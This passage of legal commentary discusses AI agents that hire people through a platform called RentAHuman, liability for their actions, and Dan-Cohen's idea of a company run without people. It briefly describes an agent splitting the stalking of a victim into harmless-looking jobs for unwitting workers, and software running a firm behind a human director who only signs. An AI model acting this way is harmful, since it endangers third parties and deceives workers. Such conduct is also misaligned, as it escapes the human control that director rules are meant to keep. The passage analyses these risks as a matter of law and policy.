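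Liability is more worrying, because an agent can divide a harmful job into innocent-looking tasks. In JURIST's example, one worker notes when someone leaves a building, another photographs an address and a third records which car is parked outside. None of them knows they are helping to track a victim. Platforms could reduce this risk by checking a customer's tasks together instead of one at a time. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, reports that early measurements of RentAHuman found kinds of abuse already occurring there, but says researchers need to study other platforms before estimating how common it is. It also treats pay-setting and workers' consent to being hired by an agent as open questions.

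RentAHuman's workers have some structural power until robots can do their errands, but that power is weak while hundreds of thousands of people offer to do the same work.

### Dan-Cohen's company without people

The legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen described the end point of this process in *Rights, Persons, and Organizations* (1986). As JURIST recounts it, a company gradually replaces its workers with machines, lets computers make its decisions, and then buys back its own shares until it has no owners. Its customers hardly notice, and its legal status barely changes, because it was already a legal person separate from the people in it.

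Modern company law puts some obstacles in the way of a company run entirely by software. In Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, every director must be a natural person, and Britain requires at least one human director. Like California's rules for schools, these rules require a human, but they protect human control rather than jobs. One director could satisfy them while approving whatever the software proposed. A legislature that wanted directors to do more than sign could make them personally liable for what the company's agents do, which would give them a reason to understand it.

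JURIST takes from Dan-Cohen the principle that the law should follow actual control rather than paperwork. That worked in *Aslam*, where the court looked beyond the contracts and found a company directing its drivers. If a company had no workers, a court doing the same would find nobody to protect. But the company would still have customers, property and a bank account, and a government could tax it, fine it or refuse it a licence without deciding whether it employed anyone.
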